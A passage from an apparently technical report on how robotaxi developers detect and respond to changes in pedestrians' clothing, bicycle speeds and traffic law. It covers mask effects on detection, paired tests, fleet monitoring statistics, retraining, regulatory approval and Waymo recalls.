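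Golob (2022), in *Analysis of face detection, face landmarking, and face recognition performance*, measured how masks affect these two steps. He took four public sets of face photographs, added masks digitally, and ran the same software on both versions. An older detector based on the directions of edges in the image found 89.0% of the original faces and 64.7% of the masked ones. A neural network found 98.5% of the original faces and 77.8% of the masked ones, so the share it missed rose almost 15-fold, from 1.5% to 22.2%.

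Golob measured landmark errors as a fraction of the distance between the eyes. For a set of 68 landmarks on faces found by the older detector, the average error rose from 0.066 to 0.171. On a face with eyes 63 millimetres apart, that is an increase from about 4 to 11 millimetres. The true loss of accuracy is larger, because he left out faces that the detector missed.

It is less certain that masks impair gaze estimation. Golob also tested five landmarks, four at the corners of the eyes and one under the nose, and the average error roughly doubled with masks, from 0.060 to 0.128. But a mask covers only the nose point. If the software misplaced that point by about a quarter of the distance between the eyes, that would explain the whole increase, and the software could still be locating the eye corners as accurately as before.

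Digital masks may also look different from real ones, which wrinkle and slip below the nose. Photographs of real masks were available well before this test. The MAFA set, published in 2017, contains 35,806 masked faces. Even so, *A Comparative Study of Face Detection Algorithms for Masked Face Detection* (2023) found no earlier survey of how well standard face detectors handle masks.

Even without masks, distance limits how well software can read pedestrians' faces. In a camera that spreads 3,840 pixels across 60 degrees, a 16-centimetre-wide face 30 metres away spans about 20 pixels. A planner that treats a visible face turned towards the car as permission to continue would be unsafe even if nobody wore a mask. If the planner waits when it cannot find a face, masks will make it wait more often, which will delay the car but should rarely cause a collision.

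### Masks and whole-body detection

Marko and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the pandemic "may require perception algorithms to be re-trained" because pedestrians were systematically wearing masks, but they cited no test. A limited search found no published measurement of how masks affect pedestrian detection for driving, although one may exist. Without such a measurement, the need for retraining is a conjecture. Losses in face detection are not evidence that retraining is needed, because a pedestrian detector can also use the legs, arms and torso.

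There is some reason to expect face masks to have only a small effect on pedestrian detection. *An Autonomous Approach to Measure Social Distances and Hygienic Practices* (Sun, Draughon and Lynch, 2020) used park cameras in Detroit to count masks. For people near a camera, the head image was about 40 by 80 pixels, cropped from the top sixth of the box around the whole person. The mask covered between 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 pixels, or about 0.5% to 2% of the box. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* also found that hidden head joints were less harmful than other hidden joints, and a mask hides only part of the head, leaving the eyes and usually the ears visible.

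A mask could still have a large effect if the detector came to depend on uncovered faces during training. This is most likely to matter when little else of the person is visible, for example when someone looks out from behind a parked van.

Pedestrians' appearance also changed quickly in the Detroit counts. Sun and colleagues analysed video from one camera on a walking and cycling path, recorded between 10 a.m. and noon from 11 March to 19 May 2020. The share of people wearing masks rose over the period, with fluctuations, and peaked at about 40% around 15 May. For the imaginary robotaxi service described earlier, the clothing assumption fails if more than 150 of 10,000 pedestrians in a monthly sample wear something outside the test set. At Detroit's peak rate, masks alone would account for about 4,000 of the 10,000.

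The true peak may have been higher than 40%. In a test on hand-labelled images, the mask classifier found only 80% of the masks, and 94% of its detections were correct. If 40% is the raw count and the classifier made errors at the same rate on the path, nearly half the people were wearing masks. The figures cover only people coming towards the camera on one path in the mornings, so they don't give the rate for Detroit as a whole, but they do show that a change of this size can happen within about two months.

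### A test in which only the clothing differs

The effect of clothing is hard to isolate from fleet recordings alone, because people wear rain capes in the rain, when the lens is also wet, and roadworkers stand among cones and flashing lights. A paired test avoids this problem by showing the system the same scene twice, changing only the clothes. Engineers could start with images, then test the outfits that cause problems on a track, recording the detector's output as well as whether the vehicle brakes.

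Volunteers of different builds are photographed standing or walking at marked positions in front of a parked vehicle, first in ordinary clothes and then in the outfit under test. Pose, distance, background and lighting have to match in both images. Suppose the detector runs on 1,000 such pairs. Pairs in which it finds the person in both images, or in neither, show no difference between the outfits. If it misses the person only in the test outfit in 30 pairs, and only in ordinary clothes in 10, the outfit raises the miss rate by 2 percentage points. If clothing made no difference, the miss in each of these 40 pairs would be equally likely to occur with either outfit, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in only about 2 of 1,000 tests.

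Digital editing makes it easy to add a mask to thousands of existing images, but the detector may react to traces of the editing. Engineers can check for this by editing some images without changing the type of clothing, such as by replacing a grey jacket with a similar grey jacket. If the detector also does worse on those images, the editing itself is lowering its performance.

AAA's procedure is a good starting point for track tests. AAA repeated any run in which the car's speed was off by more than 1.6 km/h, its lane position by more than 0.3 metres, or the dummy's path by more than 0.1 metres. However, it completed the runs in ordinary clothes before starting those in workwear, so a gradual change during the session, such as dew on the lens, could be mistaken for an effect of clothing. A paired test should run the two outfits one after the other, choosing at random which goes first. The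 software version, headlight setting and dummy must stay the same throughout.

The number of runs needed depends on what engineers measure. If they record only whether the vehicle avoids the dummy, a result significant at the 5% level requires at least six pairs of runs in which the vehicle avoids the dummy in one outfit and hits it in the other, with the same outfit avoided each time. Suppose a car avoids the dummy in 40% of runs with ordinary clothes, as the Accord did, and never with workwear. Engineers would then need 19 pairs, or 38 runs, for an 80% chance of obtaining six such pairs. AAA made ten runs with the Accord at night.

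It is more efficient to measure the distance at which the system first detects a pedestrian and keeps tracking that person. If the difference within pairs has a standard deviation of 6 metres, about 14 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 5 metres. Logging this distance separately for camera, lidar and radar would also show whether one sensor compensates for another. Because the vehicle does not have to be on a collision course, the test can use real people walking along the pavement instead of a dummy.

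Testing every combination on a track would take too long. Eight outfits, four lighting conditions and two crossing directions, with 14 pairs of runs for each combination, require 1,792 runs, or about 300 hours at ten minutes each. The image test can reduce the list, but with eight outfits and a 5% significance threshold for each, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one harmless outfit will look harmful. Engineers should repeat the test for any outfit that fails before concluding that the clothing is responsible.

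They also have to compare the detection distances with the distance the planner needs. An outfit could reduce the average detection distance from 60 to 50 metres, a clear effect, but still leave ample room for a robotaxi that needs 26. Another might leave the average unchanged but cause the system to detect one pedestrian in 20 only at 15 metres, which is too late for the robotaxi to stop comfortably.

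## Noticing changes that nobody announced

The clothing tests described above start from an outfit an engineer already suspects. When a new style of coat or a faster bicycle spreads unnoticed, the developer has to find it in measurements from the fleet or the street. The list of recorded assumptions is a good place to start. The University of York's *2.6.1 Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance on robotic and autonomous systems, advises developers to identify the assumptions the safety case depends on and to monitor those that could stop being true during operation.

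### What ISO 21448 requires

When ISO (2022) replaced its 2019 specification with the full standard 21448, it added clause 13, which covers the period after customers begin using a system. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) write in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the clause requires manufacturers to define a field monitoring process before release and run it during operation. Manufacturers may have to reconsider the risk if they discover an unknown hazard, or if an assumption about the environment or traffic regulation changes. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that one purpose of monitoring is to check whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate. Abrecht and colleagues add that monitoring must identify new risks that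 arise as the context changes.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) feeds problems found this way back into the hazard analysis. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also uses monitoring results to update the system's requirements and test cases. None of these accounts mentions how small a change the monitoring must detect, or how quickly, so the developer probably has to decide both.

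For highly automated vehicles, the standard may call for an on-board recorder. Reichenbächer and colleagues list three events it could record: an emergency reaction by the system, an unexpected takeover by the driver, and a stop in a minimal risk condition. All three normally depend on the system or the driver detecting a problem, so the recorder may store nothing if a robotaxi fails to detect a pedestrian who jumps out of the way.

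### Signals from the fleet and from outside it

Hard braking is the easiest signal to collect because every vehicle already measures its own deceleration. Suppose robotaxis brake harder than 4 m/s² in 3 of every 1,000 encounters with cyclists one spring and in 4 of every 1,000 the next. Cyclists may have become faster, but the increase could also come from more rain or from a software update that made the planner more cautious. Running the old and new software on the same streets in the same week would show whether the update contributed.

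Disagreement between sensors can reveal a weakness before it affects braking. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a design in which three sensor channels each determine the distance at which the car should react to an obstacle, and the car uses the middle value. Suppose that for pedestrians in a new kind of coat the three distances are 60, 55 and 20 metres. The car reacts at 55 metres and brakes gently, so its braking record looks normal, but a developer who logs all three distances can see that one channel is weak. If a second channel then drops to 25 metres, the car reacts at 25 metres, which is too late for the robotaxi in the earlier example, because it needs 26 metres to stop comfortably from 40 km/h.

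Prediction errors are also easy to collect, because the vehicle can usually measure where a road user went a few seconds after each prediction. As in the arrival-time test described earlier, engineers should keep the sign of each error and group the errors by type of road user. If cyclists used to be 0.2 metres ahead of their predicted position after 3 seconds and are now 0.9 metres ahead, they are probably riding faster or accelerating harder than before. Engineers can also use these records to find wrong labels. For example, a growing share of "pedestrians" travelling at 20 km/h suggests that the software is labelling e-scooter riders as pedestrians.

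A fleet cannot upload everything it records, because storage, bandwidth and data protection limit what it can send. Reichenbächer and colleagues, from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, are developing a way to compress drives into a series of actions, such as changing lane. They describe the motion in each action with an equation such as a fifth-degree polynomial, which has six coefficients. If an action lasts 5 seconds and the car measures a position 25 times a second, six coefficients replace 125 measurements. Such summaries could show that other drivers now cut in more closely, but not what pedestrians wear. For that, the developer needs images, including some from randomly chosen moments, because images saved only after hard braking help find problems but cannot show how common a type of clothing is.

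Sales figures can give early warning. Suppose a tenth of a city's bicycles are replaced each year, and the electric share of sales jumps from 10% to 30%. The electric share of bicycles in use then rises by only about 2 percentage points in the first year, which leaves time to prepare. Roadside counts show what has reached a particular street, without relying on the robotaxi's perception software. If e-scooters make up 4% of the traffic in a roadside count on a cycle path but only 1% in the fleet's records, the software is probably missing or mislabelling most of them.

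Authorities could use fleet data too. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020) proposes that companies upload detailed driving data after approval, partly so that assessors can add tests when new forms of transport change the traffic.

### How out-of-distribution detection works

Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a score for how familiar it is and flags those that score too low. One common method, the energy score, uses the category scores that an object detector already computes. If z_k is the score for category k, then, with the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar,

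S = ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

In the earlier example, an e-scooter rider scored 3 for pedestrian, 1.5 for cyclist and −2 for car, which gives S ≈ 3.2. An object unlike anything on the list scored −3, −4.5 and −8, which gives S ≈ −2.8. Softmax turned both sets of scores into the same percentages, but S keeps the difference between them.

To set the threshold, engineers compute S for, say, 100,000 familiar objects that were not in the training data and sort the results. If the 1,000th lowest is 0.5, they can flag everything below 0.5. About 1% of familiar objects will then raise a false alarm, as long as conditions stay the same. On the road, the vehicle computes S for each object it detects and saves the flagged ones for review.

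When new objects are rare, a detection method that wrongly flags only 1% of familiar objects will still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 object in 2,000 is new and the method flags 80% of those. Among a million objects, it flags 400 new ones and about 10,000 familiar ones, so only about one alarm in 26 is correct. Researchers often set the threshold so that the method accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms per million objects.

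The total number of alarms can still be informative. If a fleet normally has 10,000 alarms per million objects, and the objects are independent, random variation is about 100 either way, so the 400 alarms from new objects would stand out. But a week of fog could raise the total by more than 400, so engineers have to compare periods with similar weather.

The e-scooter rider shows the method's main weakness. The rider's score of 3.2 is far above the threshold of 0.5, so the system reports a pedestrian with high confidence and raises no alarm. A threshold high enough to catch the rider could also flag a large share of ordinary pedestrians. Abrecht and colleagues warn more generally that a network's estimates of its own uncertainty can be wrong in the same ways as its other outputs.

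As explained earlier, this method also gives no warning when a law is amended. It gives no warning about a pedestrian whom the detector misses, because it scores only objects that the detector has found.

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes a monitor that checks whole driving situations and logs as novelties those that developers did not test at design time. Like the ODD check described earlier, such a monitor would miss faster cyclists if its description of a situation omits their speed.

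### Recognising operating conditions with vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. An engineer can ask it to look for something new by describing it in words, without first collecting training images. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether four such models could recognise the conditions listed in ODD specifications.

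Researchers collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs, weather and worn surfaces. Given one plain list of labels, GPT-4o named the right condition in 40% of the images. Accuracy rose to 73% when the task was split among five prompts, each written for a specialist such as a "weather expert" and including instructions to reason step by step. Asking the model to check its own answers lowered accuracy to 36%.

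Each image had only one label, even though it might show several conditions, so this test could not measure false alarms. Ünal and colleagues measured false alarms on Mapillary Vistas, an existing set of street images with fewer and more common categories. In the table, recall is the share of labelled items that a model found, and the last column is the share of its detections that were wrong.

| Model | Recall, 232 conditions | Recall, Mapillary Vistas | Wrong detections, Mapillary Vistas |
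|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 92% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 98% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 91% | 20% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 94% | 54% |

These error shares are not directly comparable with the 1% false-alarm rate above, which is a share of familiar objects. A wrong detection by an on-board monitor could make the car leave automated mode or stop for no reason, which Ünal and colleagues note is itself a hazard in dense traffic. They consider 73% recall too low for a monitor that works alone in the vehicle, but good enough for offline uses such as checking a route in advance, where people can correct the errors.

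The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tests excluded people and vehicles, so they give no evidence about clothing or e-scooters. Offline searches still look promising for changes to signs and devices. For example, an engineer could describe Spain's flashing beacon in a sentence, run the model on stored recordings, and have people check what it finds.

### How long a rise in missed pedestrians takes to detect

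Suppose a system misses one pedestrian in every 10,000 encounters. Then 5% of people start wearing a new kind of coat that makes a miss ten times as likely. The overall miss rate becomes

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000145

That is only 1.45 times the old rate. To see how many encounters it takes to detect the rise, assume that misses follow a Poisson distribution. If the expected number of misses is μ, the probability of exactly k is

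P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

The test raises an alarm when the count reaches a limit, which is set so that the probability of an alarm is at most 5% if nothing has changed. The number of encounters then has to be large enough for the test to detect the real change about 80% of the time.

| | All pedestrians | Wearers only |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters examined | 370,000 | 3,300 |
| Total encounters needed to obtain them | 370,000 | 66,000 |
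| Expected misses at the old rate | 37 | 0.33 |
| Expected misses at the new rate | 54 | 3.3 |
| Alarm at | 48 misses | 2 misses |
| Probability of a false alarm | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Probability of detecting the change | 80% | 84% |

About 3,000 wearers would be just enough for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If engineers check 10,000 encounters a month, testing the overall rate takes 37 months, while testing wearers alone takes less than seven. The gap is wider when the coat is rare. If only 1% of people wear it, the overall rate rises by 9%. Detecting that rise takes nearly 8 million encounters, while finding 3,300 wearers takes 330,000.

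Examining only people who wear the coat requires someone to suspect it first. If engineers instead test 40 types of clothing, with 3,300 wearers of each and an alarm at two misses, they should expect nearly two false alarms even if no clothing has any effect. Requiring three misses reduces the expected number of false alarms to about 0.2, but lowers the chance of detecting the coat to 64%. Raising that chance back to 80% requires about 4,300 wearers of each type.

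Betschinske and colleagues list three assumptions behind the Poisson distribution, which ISO 21448 also uses in an annex: the expected number of events is proportional to the sample size, events are independent, and two events practically never happen at once. Pedestrians often violate the last two. If people wearing the same type of coat walk in pairs and the system always misses both or neither, one incident counts as two misses and raises the alarm, and the probability of a false alarm rises from 4.4% to about 15%. Counting each group as one encounter avoids this.

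The calculation also assumes that the old miss rate is known exactly. If engineers estimate it from an earlier period, they need roughly 750,000 encounters in each period to detect the overall rise. They must also check that the system would miss the same people at the average rate without the coat, since people may wear it mostly at night.

Finding no misses among 3,300 wearers would be weak evidence that the coat is harmless. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends estimating a failure probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), so that a short run without failures does not produce an estimate of zero. Here the estimate is 1 / 3,302, about three times the old miss rate.

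### Finding pedestrians the system never recorded

The calculation requires a count of missed pedestrians, but the vehicle's log lists only those the system detected. Engineers therefore need the raw sensor recordings, including some from moments when it detected nobody.

A large model that is too slow to run in the vehicle can relabel the recordings offline, taking minutes over each one and using later images to interpret earlier ones. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 40 km/h first detected a pedestrian at 15 metres. The offline model can trace the person back through the recording and may find that they were visible at 60 metres, 4 seconds earlier. People then check the cases where the two models disagree. If both models learned from the same images, however, they may both miss pedestrians in certain coats.

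Comparing the camera system with another sensor reduces that risk. Software can search for places where the lidar recorded a person-sized object moving at walking pace but the camera system detected nothing. Limiting the search to moving objects excludes most bins and posts, but also people standing still. The comparison cannot find anyone both sensors missed.

Comparing the results of two search methods can give an estimate of how many misses neither has found. Suppose offline labelling finds 80 missed pedestrians and the lidar comparison finds 60, including 48 of those 80. The lidar comparison therefore found 60% of the pedestrians that labelling found. If it found the same share of all missed pedestrians, there are 60 / 0.6 = 100 in total. The two methods found 92 different people, so about eight remain. This assumes that the methods fail independently. If both tend to miss people who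 are far away or partly hidden, more than eight remain.

Checking by hand is slow but feasible. At 20 seconds per encounter, 370,000 encounters take about 2,060 hours, or a little over a year's work for one person. Reviewers must also check footage in which the system found nobody, so the total would be higher. A vision-language model could reduce the work by picking out the wearers first. If it found 73% of them, whether or not the vehicle had detected them, the developer would need about 90,000 encounters instead of 66,000 to obtain 3,300 wearers.

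### What manufacturers have published

Detailed accounts of fleet monitoring are scarce. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which draws on the development of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, gives an example in which a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. If the manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly in one region or on one stretch of road, preset criteria require the system to be shut down there immediately.

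The framework also reports that all monitored parameters of the BMW system are within expected norms, but this is a company claim without counts or an independent check. Personal Pilot L3 is designed for motorways, so its record would reveal little about cyclists or pedestrians' clothes anyway.

Criteria for a shutdown have to allow for chance. If each stretch of road averages two minimal risk manoeuvres a month, then under the Poisson assumption a given stretch will have eight or more in only about one month in 900. But if the fleet covers 5,000 such stretches, five or six of them will reach eight in a typical month even though nothing has changed. The team therefore also has to check the recordings. If most of the eight manoeuvres involve the same new road marking, the marking is probably responsible, whereas unrelated causes suggest coincidence.

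## Restricting, updating and re-testing the system

Once monitoring has confirmed that cyclists ride faster or that the detector misses people in a new style of coat, the developer has to decide how the fleet should respond immediately and in the long run. These responses usually differ because engineers can lower a top speed within hours, while a tested update takes weeks. Marko and colleagues recommend that the vehicle first stop using the unsafe function, or use it only where an error would do little harm, and that the developer then look for the cause.

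### Choosing a response

The easiest response is to accept the change and record why. This is reasonable if enough margin remains, as with the outfit that cuts the detection distance from 60 to 50 metres for a robotaxi that needs 26. But accepted changes add up. If rain cuts the distance by another 15 metres and an ageing camera by 10 more, only 25 metres remain, which is less than the robotaxi needs. The record should include the remaining margin and the measurement that would reopen the decision.

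If the margin is too small, the vehicle can drive more cautiously. With a response time t, braking rate b and detection distance d, it can stop in time if

v · t + v² / (2b) ≤ d

If the robotaxi detects people in the new coat only at 15 metres, it has to slow from 40 to 29 km/h to be able to stop in time, assuming half a second to respond and comfortable braking at 3 m/s². This adds 17 seconds to a 500-metre stretch. A driver behind who wants to do 50 km/h, with oncoming traffic also at 50, has to gain 35 metres on the robotaxi to overtake it. That takes about 350 metres of clear road when the robotaxi is doing 40 km/h, but only about 170 metres when it is doing 29. Drivers are therefore more tempted to overtake and more often able to, sometimes past the pedestrian for whom the robotaxi slowed down.

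In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues propose that a vehicle with a fault, such as weakened brakes, lower its top speed or keep a larger distance instead of stopping somewhere dangerous. The paper describes a concept and reports no tests. This approach applies to a weakness in perception only if someone has measured how large the weakness is.

Excluding places or times requires no new driving software. In November 2025, after documenting 19 cases of Waymo robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses, the Austin school district asked the company to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so. School hours are easy to exclude because they are known in advance, but it is hard to avoid a style of coat that people wear all over the city. An exclusion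 also stops the fleet from recording in the excluded places or times, so the developer needs cars with human drivers to find out when it is safe to return.

A software update can remove the weakness itself, but it may not work. Waymo updated its robotaxis between 5 and 17 November 2025 because of the school-bus violations, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. A year later NHTSA was investigating whether that update had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This suggests the update may not have worked, but the period after it was also much longer than the period before, so violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a fairer test.

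A lasting restriction belongs in the stated ODD, so regulators and test engineers work from the same limits. The vehicle or its operator must be able to check it. "No cyclists above 35 km/h" fails for the reasons given earlier, but "no turn across a cycle path with a view of less than 50 metres" would work. Widening the ODD again can take longer than narrowing it. California's DMV approved a larger ODD for Waymo on 21 November 2025, and Waymo then asked a second regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, to approve a revised passenger safety plan, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*.

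Stopping the service removes the hazard most completely, but only once the vehicles are off the road. Until then, the vehicles can be obstacles themselves, and passengers may have to get out far from home. Marko and colleagues also warn that a long interruption reduces public trust, which pressures engineers to release a fix early.

### How fast each change arrives

| Change | Time available | First step | Lasting response |
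|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic law | 120 days in New York City, 25 months in Japan | Avoid the affected roads if the update is late | Tested update, ready before the start date |
| Clothing | About two months for masks in Detroit | Lower speed where the detection distance is too short | Retrained detector |
| Bicycles | Years | More caution at the cycle paths with the fastest riders | Regular updates based on yearly speed counts |

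NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers a recall over freeway construction zones, contains one of the few published timetables for a fix. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. It began installing new software on 16 June, 28 days after the restriction, and had it in every driverless vehicle by 29 June, 41 days after the restriction.

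A developer who could always work that fast would have 79 days to spare under New York's notice period. A fix for masks, if begun when someone first noticed the change, might arrive after most of the rise in mask-wearing was over, so the automated fleet would need an interim restriction. Changes in bicycle fleets leave ample time for an update, but nothing requires developers to start one.

The 41 days do not show how long it takes to collect data for a new kind of road user. The Gothenburg researchers spent a year filming for their data set, though a fleet could be much faster. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians a day and engineers want 5,000 examples of a particular coat. Collecting them takes 10 days if 5% of pedestrians wear the coat, but 500 days if only 0.1% do. Labelling them at 20 seconds each takes another 28 hours.

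They also do not show that the problem was solved. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but on 30 July its Bay Area freeway service was still only due back "in the coming days" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). In November, California barred the company from its freeways after its vehicles repeatedly entered construction zones. The Straits Times reported that Waymo then left freeways across the country and filed another recall, over closed freeway lanes.

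### How retraining can damage older abilities

A neural network keeps what it has learned in one shared set of parameters, θ. Retraining on new images changes θ in small steps that reduce the error on those images, L_new:

θ′ = θ − η · ∇L_new(θ)

Here η is the size of the step, and the gradient ∇L_new is the direction in which the error grows fastest. To a first approximation, the same step changes the error on the old images, L_old, by

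−η · ∇L_old · ∇L_new

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive and the step reduces the error on both sets of images. If they point in opposing directions, the error on the old images rises. Researchers call a severe rise of this kind catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network that learns to find people in ankle-length coats might come to rely less on legs, and then get worse at finding people whose heads and shoulders are hidden.

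The damage from retraining can be larger than the gain and still be hard to notice. In an invented example, a detector misses 1% of people in ordinary clothes and 5% of people in the new coat, who make up 5% of the people it encounters. Its overall miss rate is 1.20%. After retraining, it misses only 1.5% of people in the coat but 1.3% of everyone else, so the overall rate rises to 1.31%, an increase that a test using only people in the coat would not reveal.

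The usual precaution is to mix old images with the new ones, so that every training step uses both. This works for clothing, but after a change in traffic law someone first has to correct or remove the outdated recordings. Ullrich and colleagues also warn against expecting one model to generalise across every difference, since some environments require different behaviour. For example, a single detector should recognise pedestrians in any coat, but the minimum passing distance has to vary by location.

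### Testing and releasing an update

To find what an update has made worse, engineers run the old and new software on a fixed regression set of old cases that are not used for training. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 130. Of those 130, 60 are newly missed, and the new version also finds 30 pedestrians that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur by chance only about 2 times in 1,000. Engineers should also review the 60 newly missed cases one by one, because 20 children among them would matter more than the total.

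Regression tests also become outdated when the law changes. A planner test may still count overtaking with 1 metre of clearance as correct because that was once legal, and the updated planner will then seem to fail. The developer has to revise such tests but keep the original results, so that others can check later whether a test was changed to match the law or only to make the planner pass.

Developers next test the changed condition, for example with the paired clothing tests or arrival-time tests described earlier, using people and places that were not in the training data. They can then use simulation to repeat the condition with many speeds, gaps and street layouts. Marko and colleagues expect developers to rely on virtual tests for vehicle variants they cannot keep on site, which requires accurate models of those vehicles. If the simulated robotaxi detects a pedestrian in a coat at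 40 metres and the real one does so at 25, even thousands of successful simulated runs are weak evidence that the real one will respond in time.

Developers often release an update to a small part of the fleet first, which reveals gross faults but few rare ones. For example, if 50 robotaxis receive the update and each meets 40 pedestrians a day, they have 14,000 encounters in a week. At a rate of one miss in 10,000, they would miss 1.4 pedestrians on average. If the update triples that rate, a team that raises an alarm at five misses will notice within the week only about 41% of the time. A first week without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the miss rate hasn't risen, and the later stages of the release need monitoring as well.

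Before the release, the developer also needs a tested way to return to the previous version. That version still has the weakness that prompted the update, so the developer has to reinstate the interim restriction when returning to it. After a change in traffic law, the previous version may also be illegal to use, and the only option left may be to keep the vehicles off the affected roads.

### Reopening the safety case

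ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the international specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers the whole life of a system, including safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, testing, and measures during operation. The developer has to support an assurance argument with evidence from this work. For a retrained detector, a good test score on the new coat is only part of that evidence. The developer has to show that the new data suit the changed conditions and that the earlier claims still hold for the new version.

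The claims a developer has to reopen depend on what changed. If cyclists are faster, the developer has to review the assumed top speed, the accuracy of predictions, the detection range of the sensors and the view the planner requires before a turn. New clothing mainly affects claims about detection, while an amended law mainly affects claims about driving behaviour. After a software update, the developer also has to reopen every claim whose evidence came from the old version, unless the developer can show that the update does not affect it. Even if the developer decides to accept the change, the recorded assumption has to be reopened, and any interim restriction requires evidence that the vehicles obey it.

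### Who has to approve an update

Marko and colleagues contrast third-party certification in the EU with self-certification in the United States. In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it, and UN Regulation 156 governs later changes to its software. The authority first audits the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must then assess whether each update affects anything the type approval covers. If it does, the authority must extend the approval or grant a new one before the manufacturer releases the update. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the old software or reach a safe state.

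Correcting a street name in the map will hardly affect an automated vehicle's approval, but retraining its pedestrian detector probably will. When the authority reviews a change, someone outside the company may catch a mistake, but the fleet has to rely on a restriction for longer.

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve software before release. If a manufacturer decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must report the defect within five working days and then provide a remedy. This procedure suits faults that are discovered through an incident. But if bicycles become faster over ten years, there is no obvious day on which an adequate system becomes defective, so a developer could correct the system in routine updates, or fail to correct it, without reporting anything.

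States can add their own conditions. Since late May 2026, operators in Texas have needed an authorisation that the state can amend, suspend, restrict or revoke, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Waymo's flood recall

Waymo's recall over flooded roads is useful here because the company's federal filing gives the dates of the steps from the incident to the restriction and the recall. It is not evidence of how changes in traffic law, vehicles or appearance affect an ADS, because flooding is not one of those changes.

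On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and continued, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Floodwater from Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). The mistake was continuing after detecting the water, so training the system to recognise floods better would not by itself have prevented the incident.

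Waymo restricted its vehicles the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) called this an interim software update, but in the filing Waymo described a change to where and when the vehicles may drive. The change reached all 3,791 vehicles on 20 April, which was possible because Waymo owns the fleet and did not have to wait for owners or dealers.

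Waymo's safety board decided on 24 April to issue a recall. NHTSA dates the company's report to 1 May, five working days later. The agency's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report once the remedy was ready. Waymo must also file eight quarterly status reports, then three annual ones.

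The filing's chronology begins on 20 April, but WPXI reported that another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in San Antonio on 4 April. The two cases may have had different causes, but an assessor would still want to know whether anyone had reviewed the first before the second happened.

The interim restriction failed within a month. On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and several robotaxis got stuck. Waymo said that the streets had flooded before the authorities sent a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts were only one of its inputs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). One passenger's car got stuck three times, once after driving into the water at normal speed. Entering at normal speed is worse than the recalled fault, in which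 the vehicle slows but does not stop.

Waymo then stopped its Atlanta service for a week and suspended it in other cities, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). A restriction that depends on a warning doesn't protect anyone if the hazard arrives before the warning. Similarly, a fleet that slows down near a stadium on match days would have no restriction in place when it met thousands of people in costume at a parade missing from its calendar.

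Six months later, the company was still pausing service because of floods. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that it paused in the Bay Area at about 11 a.m. on 18 November, and that two robotaxis were blocking traffic at flooded locations. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described one stopped in a flooded crosswalk while other cars drove around it. Stopping in shallow water is safer than driving into a creek, but the stopped car obstructs other drivers during a storm.

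### Questions for an assessor

Evidence dated before the release deserves more weight than an explanation written after an incident.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What changed, and which assumption does it refute? | Dated measurements next to the recorded assumption and the components that rely on it |
| Why did the developer choose this response? | A calculation of the remaining margin, and counts of overtaking or blocked traffic if the vehicles now drive more slowly or stop |
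| Does the interim restriction start early enough? | Logs comparing the start of each restriction with the vehicles' first encounter with the hazard |
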